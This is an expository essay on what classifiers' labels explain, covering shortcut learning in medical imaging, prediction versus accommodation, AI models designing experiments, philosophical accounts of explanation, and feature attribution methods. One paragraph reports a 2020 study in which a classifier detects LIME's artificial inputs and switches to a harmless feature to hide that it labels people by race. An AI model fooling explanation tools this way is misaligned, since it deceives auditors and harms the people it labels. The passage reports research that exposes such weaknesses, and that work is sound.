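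The guarantee still holds, because it covered only days from the old source, on which nobody touched the needle. A rule based on one feature with two values comes from a family with a VC dimension of 2, so for the original 1,000 days the margin is about 0.14 and the guaranteed error is at most 23%. The actual error is now 80%. In the diary, storms came on 75% of the days when the needle read low, but when someone makes it read low, storms come on 20% of the days. These are different quantities, and the diary-keeper can't work out one from the other by collecting more days of the same kind. The difference between observing a value and setting it also matters to what counts as an explanation, which is a separate subject.

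An experiment with the needle held down for ten days would have exposed the problem quickly. Someone who applied the rule would expect seven or eight storms but would typically see about two.

A diary can sometimes replace an experiment if it records the right variable. Over the 1,000 days, storms came on 90% of low-pressure days and 2.5% of normal-pressure days, whether or not the needle was low. Once the pressure is known, the needle doesn't help predict storms. A diary-keeper who had recorded the pressure could therefore have suspected, without touching the barometer, that moving the needle wouldn't change the weather. But this inference depends on there being no other cause missing from the diary. Holding the needle down requires a weaker assumption, that the hand on the needle has no other connection with the weather.

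People often manipulate a classifier's features, as the child did with the needle. If job applicants learn that a screening program favours certain words, they will put those words in their applications, and the words will no longer indicate what they did before.

### A shortcut in chest X-rays

A change of hospital can be enough to make a classifier fail in this way, without anyone interfering. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and tested them on X-rays from Indiana. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

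The network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The Indiana figure is uncertain (95% interval 0.745 to 0.885) because only 39 of the 3,807 X-rays there showed pneumonia. But the researchers had other reasons to distrust the 0.931. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% of the NIH ones, so ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the X-rays, would have given an AUC of 0.861. A network could tell the sources apart almost perfectly, recognising 99.95% of the NIH X-rays. When Zech and colleagues scored the jointly trained network on one source at a time, so that recognising the hospital no longer helped, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

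They then tested the suspicion by building training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. When both sources had the same rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new patients from the training sources. When the rates were 9% and 1%, its score improved on the training sources but not in Indiana. This is much better evidence than the drop in AUC alone, because the researchers changed the suspected cause while holding the overall rate of disease constant.

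Researchers call a feature like the hospital's identity a shortcut if it predicts the label in the data at hand without being a sign of what the label stands for. *SHORTKIT-ML*, from April 2026, defines shortcuts partly as features that are unstable when the source of cases changes. It lists other medical examples, such as chest drains, which a classifier can detect instead of the collapsed lungs they treat. It also warns that hospitals increasingly build several tools on one large pre-trained network, so a shortcut in that network can spread to all of them.

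The clause about instability overstates what a test at a second site can detect. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, assembled training data in a way that was common in the first year of the pandemic, taking X-rays with COVID-19 from one collection and those without it from another. Any systematic difference between the collections therefore separated the classes perfectly. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from elsewhere. Some of the remaining performance was probably also due to shortcuts, because patient positioning differed between the classes in the same way in both sets of data. A test at a second site won't detect a shortcut that works at both sites, so someone planning such a test needs to know how the sites differ and should prefer a second site where the suspected shortcut fails.

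Many medical studies do not test their classifiers at a second site. *From promise to practice*, a 2025 review of AI in abdominal radiology, covered more than 220 validation studies and found that fewer than 20% had used outside data. *Beyond the Black Box*, an August 2026 review of AI in neurosurgery, put the share at 16.7% for studies of blood vessels in the brain. A doctor who reads a high accuracy figure in this literature should therefore assume, unless the study states otherwise, that it applies to the hospitals that supplied the training data. We cannot tell from these reviews' figures how many of the untested classifiers would fail elsewhere.

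### Whether success at another hospital is a prediction

Some classifiers still do well when used at a new hospital. In *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) argue that such a classifier has usually achieved less than a scientific theory does when it predicts something new. Machine-learning engineers call every output a prediction, but philosophers often use the word more strictly and contrast it with accommodation. As the philosopher Roger White defines the terms, a theory accommodates a fact if someone constructed it to entail that fact, and predicts the fact if it entails it without having been constructed to do so. Einstein's general relativity predicted that the sun would bend starlight by a certain amount. If he had adjusted the theory until it gave that amount, the agreement would have impressed people less. On this view, what matters is whether the fact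 shaped the theory, not when anyone learned of it.

Pizzochero and Ratti apply the definitions to trained networks. A network's design fixes a huge collection of possible weight settings, and training selects one of them. A correct output is an accommodation if training selected the network to give that output for that input, and a prediction otherwise. They deny that every correct label for an unseen case is a prediction, because they think training selects a network for patterns and not for single cases.

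The notion of a pattern here is Daniel Dennett's. An image of 900 black and white dots can always be described by listing every dot. If the dots form five evenly spaced bars, a much shorter description will do, and for Dennett this makes the pattern real. A trained classifier is likewise a compressed description of how inputs go with labels. If a new case contains only patterns that training already selected for, a correct label for it is an accommodation, even though the case is new.

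In their own experiment, for example, they trained a standard network, ResNet18, to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. The training data were up to 32,000 small patches of tissue images from one Dutch hospital, half of which pathologists had labeled cancerous. They trained the network five times from different random starts, each time holding back two of the hospital's ten slides. The average AUC was 0.98 on the held-back slides and 0.94 on 34,904 patches from a second Dutch hospital, which prepares and stains its slides differently.

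Pizzochero and Ratti infer that the network had learned two kinds of pattern, those produced by the first hospital's slide preparation and those that distinguish cancerous from healthy tissue at both hospitals. A new patch from the first hospital has both kinds, and training selected for both, so they count a correct label for it as pure accommodation. A patch from the second hospital shares the cancer patterns but is stained differently, so a correct label for it is part accommodation and part prediction. A pure prediction would need a patch that shared no patterns with the training data, and a correct label for it would be luck.

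To measure the mixture, they use the last layer before the output, where the network represents each patch as a list of 512 numbers. They define a prediction score

S = (average distance from the patch to its k nearest training patches) / √2

after scaling each list to length 1. A score of 0 means, when k is 1, that the patch coincides with a training patch, and a score of 1 means that it is as unlike the training patches as this representation allows. With k = 10, the correctly labelled patches from the second hospital had a median score of 0.11, and none scored above 0.36. The mislabelled ones had a median of 0.19. The network also tended to be less confident, even when right, about patches that lay further from its training data. The authors conclude that most successful outputs lean towards accommodation, and that the outputs most like predictions are the ones most likely to be wrong.

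They repeated the measurement on ESM-2, a 650-million-weight network that fills in missing parts of protein sequences. They gave it 300 proteins whose database entries date from 2026, about five years after ESM-2's training data ended. For its 5,583 correct answers, the median score was between 0.16 and 0.22, depending on k.

The argument from patterns is stronger than the measurements. Training shapes the last layer so that patches of the same class lie close together, so a patch that the network labels correctly and confidently will tend to lie near training patches, almost regardless of how the original image looked. This makes it less surprising that the errors have higher scores. The scores also barely differ between hospitals. Correctly labelled patches had median scores of 0.10 to 0.18 at the first hospital and 0.10 to 0.19 at the second, depending on k. Pizzochero and Ratti take this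 as support for their view, but it may also mean that distances in the last layer don't reflect differences in staining, which were the reason for using a second hospital. The tens of thousands of patches also came from ten slides at each hospital, so there are far fewer independent cases than patches.

They also consider whether their argument would apply to theories as well. General relativity shares patterns with facts that Einstein already knew, so perhaps it merely accommodated the bending of starlight. They reply that he chose the theory partly for general principles that did not come from the data, and that part of what it implies about starlight follows from these principles. The constraints on a trained network, by contrast, are generic and would be the same for tissue or traffic signs. This seems right about ResNet18 but less clearly right about a system like AlphaFold, whose designers,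 as Andrews describes, wrote chemistry into the score that training lowers. Whether an output is a prediction in the strict sense may therefore depend on how much knowledge of the subject the designers built in. If so, the distinction would separate some networks from others as well as networks from theories.

Pizzochero and Ratti think success at the second hospital confirms a classifier better than success at the first, because a network that relied only on the first hospital's staining would have done just as well there but failed elsewhere. They also allow that a network can contribute something new, such as a link between images and diagnoses that no theory supplied. But they reject the argument that a successful network must have captured its subject because its success would otherwise be a miracle. Its success is unsurprising if training selected it for the same patterns that recur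 in the new cases.

### Machines that choose their own data

The contrast between passive learners and active scientists may also be out of date, because in active learning a program chooses which cases a person should label next. A hospital with 100,000 scans and enough money to have 1,000 of them labelled might let the program pick those on which its current classifier is least certain. This saves labels, but the program can choose only among scans that exist. In the weather diary, it could select days when the needle was low, but not a day when someone held the needle down. Because the chosen scans are not a random sample, the engineer also needs a separate random sample to estimate the error rate.

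Newer systems also design and run experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested how well AI models do this on eight research problems in machine learning, such as choosing training data or adapting an existing network. The model under test decided which experiment to run and drew conclusions from the result. A second AI model, the same in every run, wrote the code, which separated skill in experimenting from skill in programming. Human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each problem set the standard. The experts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same result (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

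These experiments are interventions, because the model changes how a network trains and observes the effect. Machines therefore no longer learn only from data that someone else has recorded. With extra time to think, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, commonly wrote down numerical predictions before an experiment and listed the results that would make it stop, a practice similar to Popper's rule that scientists should say in advance what would refute a theory.

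In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human researchers first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random start, so it was less able to tell a real improvement from chance. Jaffe and Sherburn had also classified 540 official submissions by AI models, and found no component new to the literature in those or in the human submissions.

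The conditions of the test matter more. Each problem came with a scoring rule and with practice data from the same source as the final test data, so the models chose experiments to do well on one fixed source. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn also ran the test without the scoring rule and practice data. Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts, who still had both, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance, but a drop is what one would expect if part of the models' skill depends on having a reliable score to pursue. Opus 5.0 often responded by assembling its own test data from public collections, which is close to what a careful scientist would do.

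Models also differ in how much they expose their claims to refutation. *rTaste* (2026) examined small experiments that AI models proposed after reading a recent paper. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol more often went beyond the paper and committed in advance to strict tests, and their ideas passed less often. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 stayed closer to the paper, and their ideas passed more often. A follower of Popper would not take the higher pass rate as a sign of better science. Most of the models' proposals were obvious next steps, though the study had no human comparison group.

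Machines can now run experiments too, so their data environments differ from people's in usual practice and not in kind. Records of a low barometer needle do differ in kind from the results of holding the needle down, but people and machines can use either sort of evidence. The finished rule does not show which sort produced it. One person might arrive at "if the pressure is low, forecast a storm" from a long diary and another from experiments on the atmosphere. Their rules would be identical and score the same 96%, but the second person would have better grounds for expecting the rule to keep working if conditions changed.

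## Saying which "why" question the label leaves open

A sailor who hears the forecast "storm" and asks why may want to know what the forecaster looked at, what is happening in the atmosphere, or why a forecast should keep her in harbour. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, described explanation as answering "why?" rather than only "what?". A label answers "what?" and leaves at least five "why" questions open, and answering one of them may not help answer the others.

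### Five questions about one mammogram

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) discuss a neural network that sorts mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, into four categories from fatty to dense. Dense tissue is a risk factor for breast cancer. The network learned from 41,479 mammograms. On 8,977 others, it agreed with expert assessments 77% of the time across the four categories, and 87% of the time when choosing only between dense and not dense. In clinical use, these figures were 90% and 94%. Suppose the network labels a woman's mammogram "dense", and she asks why.

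| What "why" can mean | An answer for this mammogram |
|---|---|
| Why did the machine give this output? | The network's weights turned the pixel values into scores, and "dense" got the highest. |
| Why does the case belong to the class? | Her breasts contain a lot of glandular and fibrous tissue and little fat, partly because of her genes and her age. |
| Why does the class hang together? | Such tissue blocks more X-rays than fat does, so it looks white on the image and can hide tumours, which also look white. |
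| What would have to change for the case to fall elsewhere? | For a different label, the pixels. For different breasts, the balance of tissue and fat. |
| Why should anyone believe the label? | In the clinic, the network and the radiologists agreed 94% of the time on whether tissue was dense. |

An engineer with a copy of the network could repeat every step of its calculation and still not know why the woman's tissue is dense. A geneticist might know why without having heard of the network. The difference between explaining the output and explaining the tissue is clearest when the network is wrong. If it outputs "dense" when her tissue isn't dense, we can still explain the output, but the question of why her tissue is dense has no answer.

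Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, similarly distinguishes asking for an explanation from asking for a reason to believe. Someone who hears a forecast that a hurricane will veer out into the Atlantic may ask "why should this be so?" as a request for evidence. Unlike a request for evidence, a request for an explanation normally presupposes that the claim is true. Hempel still thought the two were connected, because an adequate explanation of a fact would also give grounds for believing it.

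A medical example from Salmon's *Statistical Explanation* (1971) counts against this connection. Paresis, a late complication of syphilis, occurs only in people with untreated latent syphilis, but only a small percentage of them develop it. Salmon argues that the syphilis explains a patient's paresis. Yet a doctor who knew only about the syphilis should have expected the patient not to develop paresis. We can also have grounds for belief without an explanation, as with the 94%. The woman learns nothing about her tissue from that figure beyond the label, and the figure would be weaker evidence even for the label if the radiologists saw the network's answer before giving their own.

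The question about change needs two answers because the label and the tissue can change separately. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, considers a person who wants to know which inputs close to their own would have reversed a classifier's unwelcome decision. For the mammogram, the answer might be a slightly darker image, which a technician could produce by adjusting the exposure without any change in the density of the woman's breasts.

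The reasons for grouping women into a breast density class have little to do with any one woman. Density varies continuously, so the class exists partly because radiologists had to draw the lines somewhere. That doesn't explain why a particular woman falls on one side of a line. Her genes may help explain that, but not why radiologists find the line useful.

Even after someone picks one of the five questions, that question may be incomplete. For van Fraassen (1980), an explanation is an answer to a why-question, which asks why one thing happened rather than certain alternatives. In his example, someone who asks why an electrical conductor is warped may want to know why this conductor is warped and another one isn't, or why it is warped now when it used to be straight. Likewise, the woman may wonder why her breasts are denser than her sister's, or why they are denser than they were last year.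 A gene might be a good answer to the first question, but it can't be the whole answer to the second, because she had the same genes last year.

### Deriving a storm from laws

The main philosophical accounts of explanation can help with the question of why a case belongs to its class. In the weather diary, this means asking why there was a storm on a particular day. On Hempel's best-known account, an explanation is a deductive argument:

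C₁, …, Cₖ (particular facts)
L₁, …, Lₙ (general laws)
therefore E (the event)

The premises must be true, and E must not follow without the laws. Hempel uses an observation by the philosopher John Dewey, who was washing up and stood hot glasses from the suds upside down on a plate. Soap bubbles came out from under the rims and then shrank back. The hot glass had warmed the cool air trapped inside, which expanded and pushed the soap film outwards. The bubbles shrank when the glass and the air cooled. Given these facts and the laws of gases and heat, the bubbles were to be expected.

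A bare label supplies only E. The rule behind the label adds that the needle was low and that 75% of days with a low needle bring storms, so a storm was likely. Hempel also accepted explanations from statistical laws if they made the event highly probable, so this argument has roughly the right form. But he could object that the 75% regularity isn't a law. A law about gases supports the claim that the oxygen in a cylinder would have expanded if someone had heated it at constant pressure. Even if all the members of a school board are bald, it doesn't follow that Robert Crocker would be bald if he were a member. The regularity about the needle is like the one about the school board, because pushing the needle down on a calm day would not have brought a storm.

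Yet some classifiers rest on genuine laws and still don't explain what they label. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a flagpole on level ground is as tall as its shadow is long. A classifier that measured shadows then and labelled poles "over 10 metres" would never be wrong, and its user could derive each label from the laws of optics. But the length of a shadow doesn't explain the height of a pole. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, the flagpole is one of the standard counterexamples to Hempel's account. The usual diagnosis is that the pole causes the shadow, not the other way round.

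Van Fraassen disputed this diagnosis with a story about a tower whose builder chose its height so that it would cast a shadow of a certain length. He thought that the shadow does explain the height in that case. Philip Kitcher and Salmon replied that the builder's wish for such a shadow explains the height. Their reply is convincing, since the wish, unlike the shadow, came before the tower.

### Screening off the needle

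Hempel's account also allows explanations that cite irrelevant facts. In one of Salmon's examples, John Jones regularly takes his wife's birth control pills. Every man who does so avoids pregnancy, so it follows that Jones will too. A classifier that recorded only whether men took the pills could label every man "will not become pregnant" and always be right, but the pills would not be the reason.

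Salmon therefore proposed that an explanation should cite whatever changes the probability of the event, even if the event remains unlikely. Such an explanation needs the overall probability, a division of the cases into groups that no further relevant fact would split, the probability in each group, and the group the case belongs to. A label with a probability seems to supply much of this. The barometer rule divides days into those with a low needle, 75% of which are stormy, and the rest, 3.6% of which are stormy, and it places today in one of these groups.

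What is missing is that the groups should be uniform. The days with a low needle are a mixture of low-pressure days, of which 90% were stormy, and normal-pressure days, of which only 2.5% were. Once the diary-keeper knows the pressure, the needle no longer helps: at low pressure, storms came on 171 of the 190 days with a low needle and on 9 of the 10 days without one, which is 90% in both cases. Salmon, borrowing a term from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, would describe the pressure as screening off the needle from the storm:

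P(storm | low pressure, low needle) = P(storm | low pressure) ≠ P(storm | low needle)

The values are 0.90, 0.90 and 0.75. The needle doesn't screen off the pressure, because someone who already knows that the needle is low still learns something from the pressure. Salmon's rule is that a screened-off factor has no explanatory value, so the needle, which the pressure screens off, does not explain the storm.

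Salmon also offers a way to measure what a division of the cases achieves. It is four times the average squared distance between the groups' probabilities and the overall probability, and it runs from 0 to 1. For the pressure it is

4 × [0.2 × (0.9 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0.025 − 0.2)²] = 0.49

The same sum for the needle gives about 0.36. By this measure, the needle captures nearly three quarters of the difference pressure makes, although the needle itself makes no difference. This is why a classifier can do well with a symptom. Salmon allowed that a symptom seems to have real explanatory value for people who don't yet know that it is only a symptom.

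Even a diary that records the pressure leaves the direction of causation open, because the counts would be the same if the needle moved the air pressure and the pressure then brought the storms. The pressure screens off the needle in both cases, but tying the needle down would change the weather only in the imaginary one. People rule that case out because they know how barometers work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a general defect of Salmon's account, since different causal structures can produce the same probabilities. Salmon later gave up trying to define explanation in purely statistical terms.

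### Changing the label and changing the weather

Woodward's account of explanation avoids this problem by asking what would happen under an intervention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an intervention can be any process that changes one thing from outside the system in the right way, whether or not a person is involved. A spring that breaks and drops the needle counts as an intervention, just as the child tying it down does, provided that the break also has no other connection with the weather.

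Explaining a storm in this way requires a relationship between the storm and some other factor that still holds when an intervention changes that factor. Woodward (1997) calls such a relationship invariant and distinguishes it from a law of nature. The barometer rule contains an invariant relationship, but it connects the needle with the label. In the table below, the needle figures follow from the diary, and the pressure figures assume that the diary's percentages would still hold if something set the pressure from outside.

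| What the intervention sets | Days labelled "storm" | Days with a storm |
|---|---|---|
| Needle low | 100% | 20% |
| Needle not low | 0% | 20% |
| Pressure low | 95% | 90% |
| Pressure normal | 5% | 2.5% |

The top two rows fully explain the label but don't explain the storm. Someone who knew only the barometer rule could fill in the middle column for the needle, and might wrongly assume the last column was similar. Filling in the bottom two rows requires information about the atmosphere and the instrument, which neither the label nor the rule provides.

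Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, draws the same distinction for machine learning in general. A person may want to know what caused a particular output, whether or not the features involved cause anything in the world. Or they may want to use the machine to look for causes of something outside it. Because "cause" is the correct word in both cases, it is easy to mistake an answer about the machine for an answer about the weather.

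### What happens in between

Intervening on the pressure would show that low pressure causes storms, but not how. Philosophers who explain by mechanisms want to know a system's parts, what each part does, and how the parts are organised to produce the outcome. Part of the mechanism of a storm is that air flows towards the region of low pressure and rises there. As the air rises it cools, water vapour condenses, and the heat this releases makes the air rise faster. These steps lie between the low pressure and the storm in space and time, as well as in the order of causes.

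A label gives the outcome but none of the steps that lead to it. The barometer rule adds an instrument that isn't one of those steps. The model that includes air pressure has the right starting point, but it also leaves out the mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a randomised trial can likewise show that a drug causes recovery without showing how the drug works. Páez borrows an example from the philosopher Henk de Regt, in which a student correctly answers that global warming happens because of increasing carbon dioxide. She knows the cause, but she may not understand the warming, which would require a model of the climate that includes the greenhouse effect.

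It is hard to say how much of a mechanism an explanation needs to include. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's model of the nerve impulse gives a role to channels that open and close in the cell's membrane, but leaves out the molecular machinery that opens and closes them. The philosopher Carl Craver therefore regards it as only a sketch of a mechanism. Others reply that leaving out detail can improve an explanation, or at least not harm it. If they are right, a sailor who knows that low pressure brings storms may have all the explanation she needs. She would not have it if she knew only about the barometer's needle, however well she understood the springs and levers that move it.

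Erasmus and colleagues apply several of these accounts to the mammogram network. Following Hempel, they treat the network's weights as law-like premises and the pixels as particular facts, and derive the label from them. For a mechanistic explanation, they treat the nodes and layers as the parts and the signals between them as the activities. The result may be far too long for anyone to follow, but they argue that being hard to understand doesn't make it any less of an explanation.

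Páez objects that weights are particular facts about one device and lack the generality of laws, which is a fair point against calling them laws in Hempel's sense. He also thinks nobody can check the weights in the hidden layers, because many different settings would give equally accurate outputs. That seems wrong, since an engineer who has the trained network can open the file and read them. His further objection, that the signals are mathematical and so can't be causes, is stronger against the older accounts than against Woodward's, which he considers a more natural fit. An engineer can change the value at one node and see whether the label changes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability do much of their work this way, and according to *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), they try to understand networks through causal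 explanations. But both sides of this dispute are discussing why the machine gave its output, and even if Erasmus and colleagues are completely right, that would not explain to the woman why her tissue is dense.

### Labels that do explain

Doctors nevertheless explain things with labels. A child has a fever, a cough and a rash, the doctor diagnoses measles, and the parents have learned why the child is ill. Hempel uses a class name in the same way in an example that Salmon repeats, where a crystal turns a flame yellow because it is a sodium salt and all sodium salts do that. Similarly, someone who learns that an unseen animal is a deer can infer that it has hooves, eats plants and suckles its young. Philosophers call a class a natural kind if its members share many properties for some underlying reason. If "measles" explains a rash when a doctor says it, it is hard to see why it wouldn't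 when a classifier outputs the same word.

One reply is that the explanation comes from the theory attached to the label, and two examples support this. "Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis" means scarring of the lungs with no known cause. A classifier might recognise it in scans without a single error, but a patient who asked why his lungs were scarred would learn from the label only that nobody knows. With measles, the label came first and the theory was added later. Doctors diagnosed the disease for centuries before anyone isolated the virus in 1954. A doctor in 1900 could have given a child the same diagnosis as a doctor in 2000, but could not have described what the virus does in the body.

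The label is still part of the explanation. A law about all sodium salts can't explain why this flame is yellow until someone establishes that this crystal is a sodium salt. In Hempel's scheme the label is one of the particular facts, and the argument fails without it. The doctor's diagnosis in 1900 also implied that the rash and the cough had a single cause, that the child had caught the disease from someone, and that keeping the child away from that person would have prevented it. Woodward's account requires answers of these kinds. The philosopher Stuart Glennan calls a model that represents a disease as one cause with one effect "the sketchiest of mechanism sketches", so he still counts it as a sketch of a mechanism.

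A class can support reliable predictions without explaining them. All table salt that a witch has touched with her wand dissolves in water, so the label "hexed salt" supports a reliable prediction. But unhexed salt dissolves too, so the hexing is irrelevant. "Table salt" is a better label, and Salmon counts it as part of an explanation. But he points out that the other substances are a mixed group, since sugar and baking soda dissolve and sand and gold do not. An account of what distinguishes all the substances that dissolve from those that don't would explain more than the label "table salt" does.

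A good label explains other facts about a case, but not why the case belongs to the class. Measles explains a child's rash, but not why the child has measles. Similarly, dense tissue explains the white areas on a mammogram and a storm explains a broken mast, but these labels don't explain why the tissue is dense or why there is a storm.

The explanation may also run in the opposite direction to the classifier's calculation, as with Aristotle's planets. A program that diagnoses measles from photographs of skin infers the disease from the spots, but the disease explains the spots. The disease explains the program's evidence only if that evidence is an effect of the disease. Pneumonia explains a cloudy patch on an X-ray, but it doesn't explain which hospital took the X-ray, and some networks have relied partly on the hospital to diagnose it. Their labels may be right for reasons their users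 don't know.

### Recognising a deer's tracks

In a 2013 post on his blog Evolving Thoughts, *The relation of classification to abductive reasoning*, the philosopher John Wilkins argues that classification comes before explanation. Recognising a species, he says, explains nothing but raises the question of why the pattern is there. People draw the usual answer, that parents produce offspring like themselves, from what they already know about living things. Similarly, someone who finds tracks in the snow has to tell hooves from claws, and four feet from two, before concluding that a deer made them. Sorting the tracks this way makes it possible to ask what made them, but doesn't explain them as the deer does.

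In an earlier post on Evolving Thoughts, Wilkins describes classifying without a theory as a third activity beside induction and deduction. He retells a story from the biologist Ernst Mayr, who found in Papua in the 1930s that local hunters recognised the same species of birds as he did, with one exception on which western ornithologists also disagreed. When the biologist Edward O. Wilson tried the same thing with ants, the local people distinguished only a few kinds where he counted several dozen. Wilkins's explanation is that the hunters depended on birds for their living, not on ants. If so, how finely people divide things depends on what they need. The story is an anecdote, and the hunters surely had their own beliefs about why birds of a kind resemble one another, but it is some evidence that people can classify things the same way even when they explain them very differently.

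The biologist Kirk Fitzhugh rejects this order. He holds that species are themselves explanatory hypotheses, a view Wilkins says he can't make sense of. A reader of the blog raised a more specific difficulty about evolutionary trees. Programs that build them compare many possible trees and keep the one that best fits the data, which looks like choosing the best explanation. Wilkins holds that the tree is a pattern in the data and that common descent explains it. This works for someone who only groups animals by resemblance, but it is less convincing for someone who reads each fork in the tree as an ancestral population that split in two, because such a split would help explain why the animals resemble one another.

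Wilkins limits his claim to the early stages of an inquiry and allows that scientists can revise a classification as they learn more. This has often happened in medicine. Consumption, a wasting disease of the lungs, and scrofula, a swelling of the neck, were once separate diagnoses. After Robert Koch identified the bacterium that causes tuberculosis in 1882, doctors came to regard both as forms of one disease. A classifier trained on diagnoses from 1850 could have told the two apart without error, but its accuracy would not have shown that they had the same cause.

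## Finding out what the classifier relied on

The classifier for consumption and scrofula might have relied on the state of the lungs, the swelling of the neck, or the handwriting of a doctor who mostly saw one of the two diseases. If the classifier were a large network, an engineer could read every weight without learning much, because there may be millions of them and no single weight stands for a neck or a lung. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) call this prediction opacity and distinguish it from the opacity of the training process that produced the weights.

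The usual way to investigate what a classifier relied on is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) follows Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg in distinguishing an explanation's plausibility, how convincing it is to a reader, from its faithfulness, how accurately it reflects what the model does. A heat map that covers the lungs on an X-ray will look plausible to a radiologist whether or not the network used the lungs.

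### Splitting a score among the features

Suppose a classifier takes two signals, a low barometer reading and heavy cloud, and outputs a storm score between 0 and 1. The score is 0.05 with neither signal, 0.60 with a low reading alone, 0.20 with cloud alone, and 0.90 with both. Today both signals are present. Feature attribution methods give each signal a number for how much it contributed to the 0.90.

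One way to get these numbers is a local surrogate, a simple formula that imitates the classifier near a single case. The best-known method, LIME, makes altered copies of the case, records the classifier's score for each copy, gives more weight to copies close to the original, and fits a straight-line formula to the results. In this example there are only four possible days. If all four count equally, the best formula gives 0.625 to the needle and 0.225 to cloud. If the day with neither signal is too unlike today to count, the formula becomes

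score = −0.10 + 0.70 × needle + 0.30 × cloud

where each signal is 1 if present and 0 if absent. This fits the other three days exactly, but the needle's share has risen from 0.625 to 0.70 although the classifier is the same. The user has to decide what counts as near, and the answer depends on that decision.

The altered copies can also be unlike the inputs the classifier receives in use. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues used this weakness to build a classifier that labeled real people by race but switched to a harmless feature whenever an input looked like one of LIME's artificial copies. LIME's explanations then pointed to the harmless feature.

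Shapley values come from a 1953 paper in which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Applied to a classifier, the method adds the features one at a time, notes how much each raises the score when it arrives, and averages over all the orders in which they could arrive:

| Order of arrival | Needle adds | Cloud adds |
|---|---|---|
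| Needle, then cloud | 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55 | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 |
| Cloud, then needle | 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 | 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 |
| Average | 0.625 | 0.225 |

The two averages add up to 0.85, which is exactly the difference between today's score and the score with neither signal. With d features, the value for feature j is

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every group S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in the group, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present. Twenty features form more than a million groups, so the widely used SHAP methods usually estimate the values or exploit the structure of the classifier.

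It is harder to define "absent" for a feature that always has some value. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe two common answers. The marginal version fills in the missing feature with values from other cases, ignoring the features that are present, while the conditional version uses values that usually go with those features. The two agree only if the features are independent.

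The two versions give different results for the weather diary. The original barometer rule, which ignores air pressure, forecast a storm on 230 of the 1,000 days, so its average output is 0.23. On a day when both the needle and the pressure are low, its output is 1. The marginal version attributes the whole difference of 0.77 to the needle. The conditional version attributes 0.36 to the pressure and 0.41 to the needle, because the needle is low, and the rule forecasts a storm, on 95% of low-pressure days. Both calculations are correct, but only the marginal version shows what the rule used, since the conditional version credits the pressure for helping to predict the needle's position.

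For photographs, many methods start from the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as each pixel becomes slightly brighter. Plotting these rates gives a saliency map. It answers a question about very small changes, and fails where the score has levelled off. If a storm score rises with wind speed up to 80 km/h and stays at 0.95 above that, its gradient at 100 km/h is zero, although the wind is the reason for the high score. Integrated Gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the case x:

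φⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × average over the line of ∂f/∂xⱼ

With no wind as the baseline, the wind now gets credit for the whole rise. But for photographs, users often choose a black image as the baseline. Any black pixel then has xⱼ − x′ⱼ = 0 and gets no credit, even if the network recognised a crow by its black feathers.

### What an attribution leaves undecided

These methods often disagree about the same output. Sarpong and Commey report that Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six of them on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers. That fairly describes the example of the pressure and the needle. But many users have a question with one right answer, such as whether a little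 more wind would raise the storm score, and they need to know whether an attribution can answer it.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that popular attribution methods often can't show what a classifier relied on. The theorems cover every method that, like SHAP and Integrated Gradients, is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the case's score and the average score at the baseline. It is linear if, when the features don't interact, each gets the attribution it would have had on its own.

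The reason is easiest to see when wind speed is the only feature. Suppose the score is 0.1 with no wind and 0.7 at today's 60 km/h. Completeness then requires an attribution of 0.6, whatever the scores at speeds in between. One classifier's score might rise steadily through 60 km/h, while another's might rise to 0.9 at 50 km/h and be falling by 60. Both get an attribution of 0.6, yet a little more wind would raise the first score and lower the second. An attribution of zero has the same problem, since it requires only that the scores at zero and 60 km/h be equal. Linearity extends the problem to classifiers with many features that don't interact.

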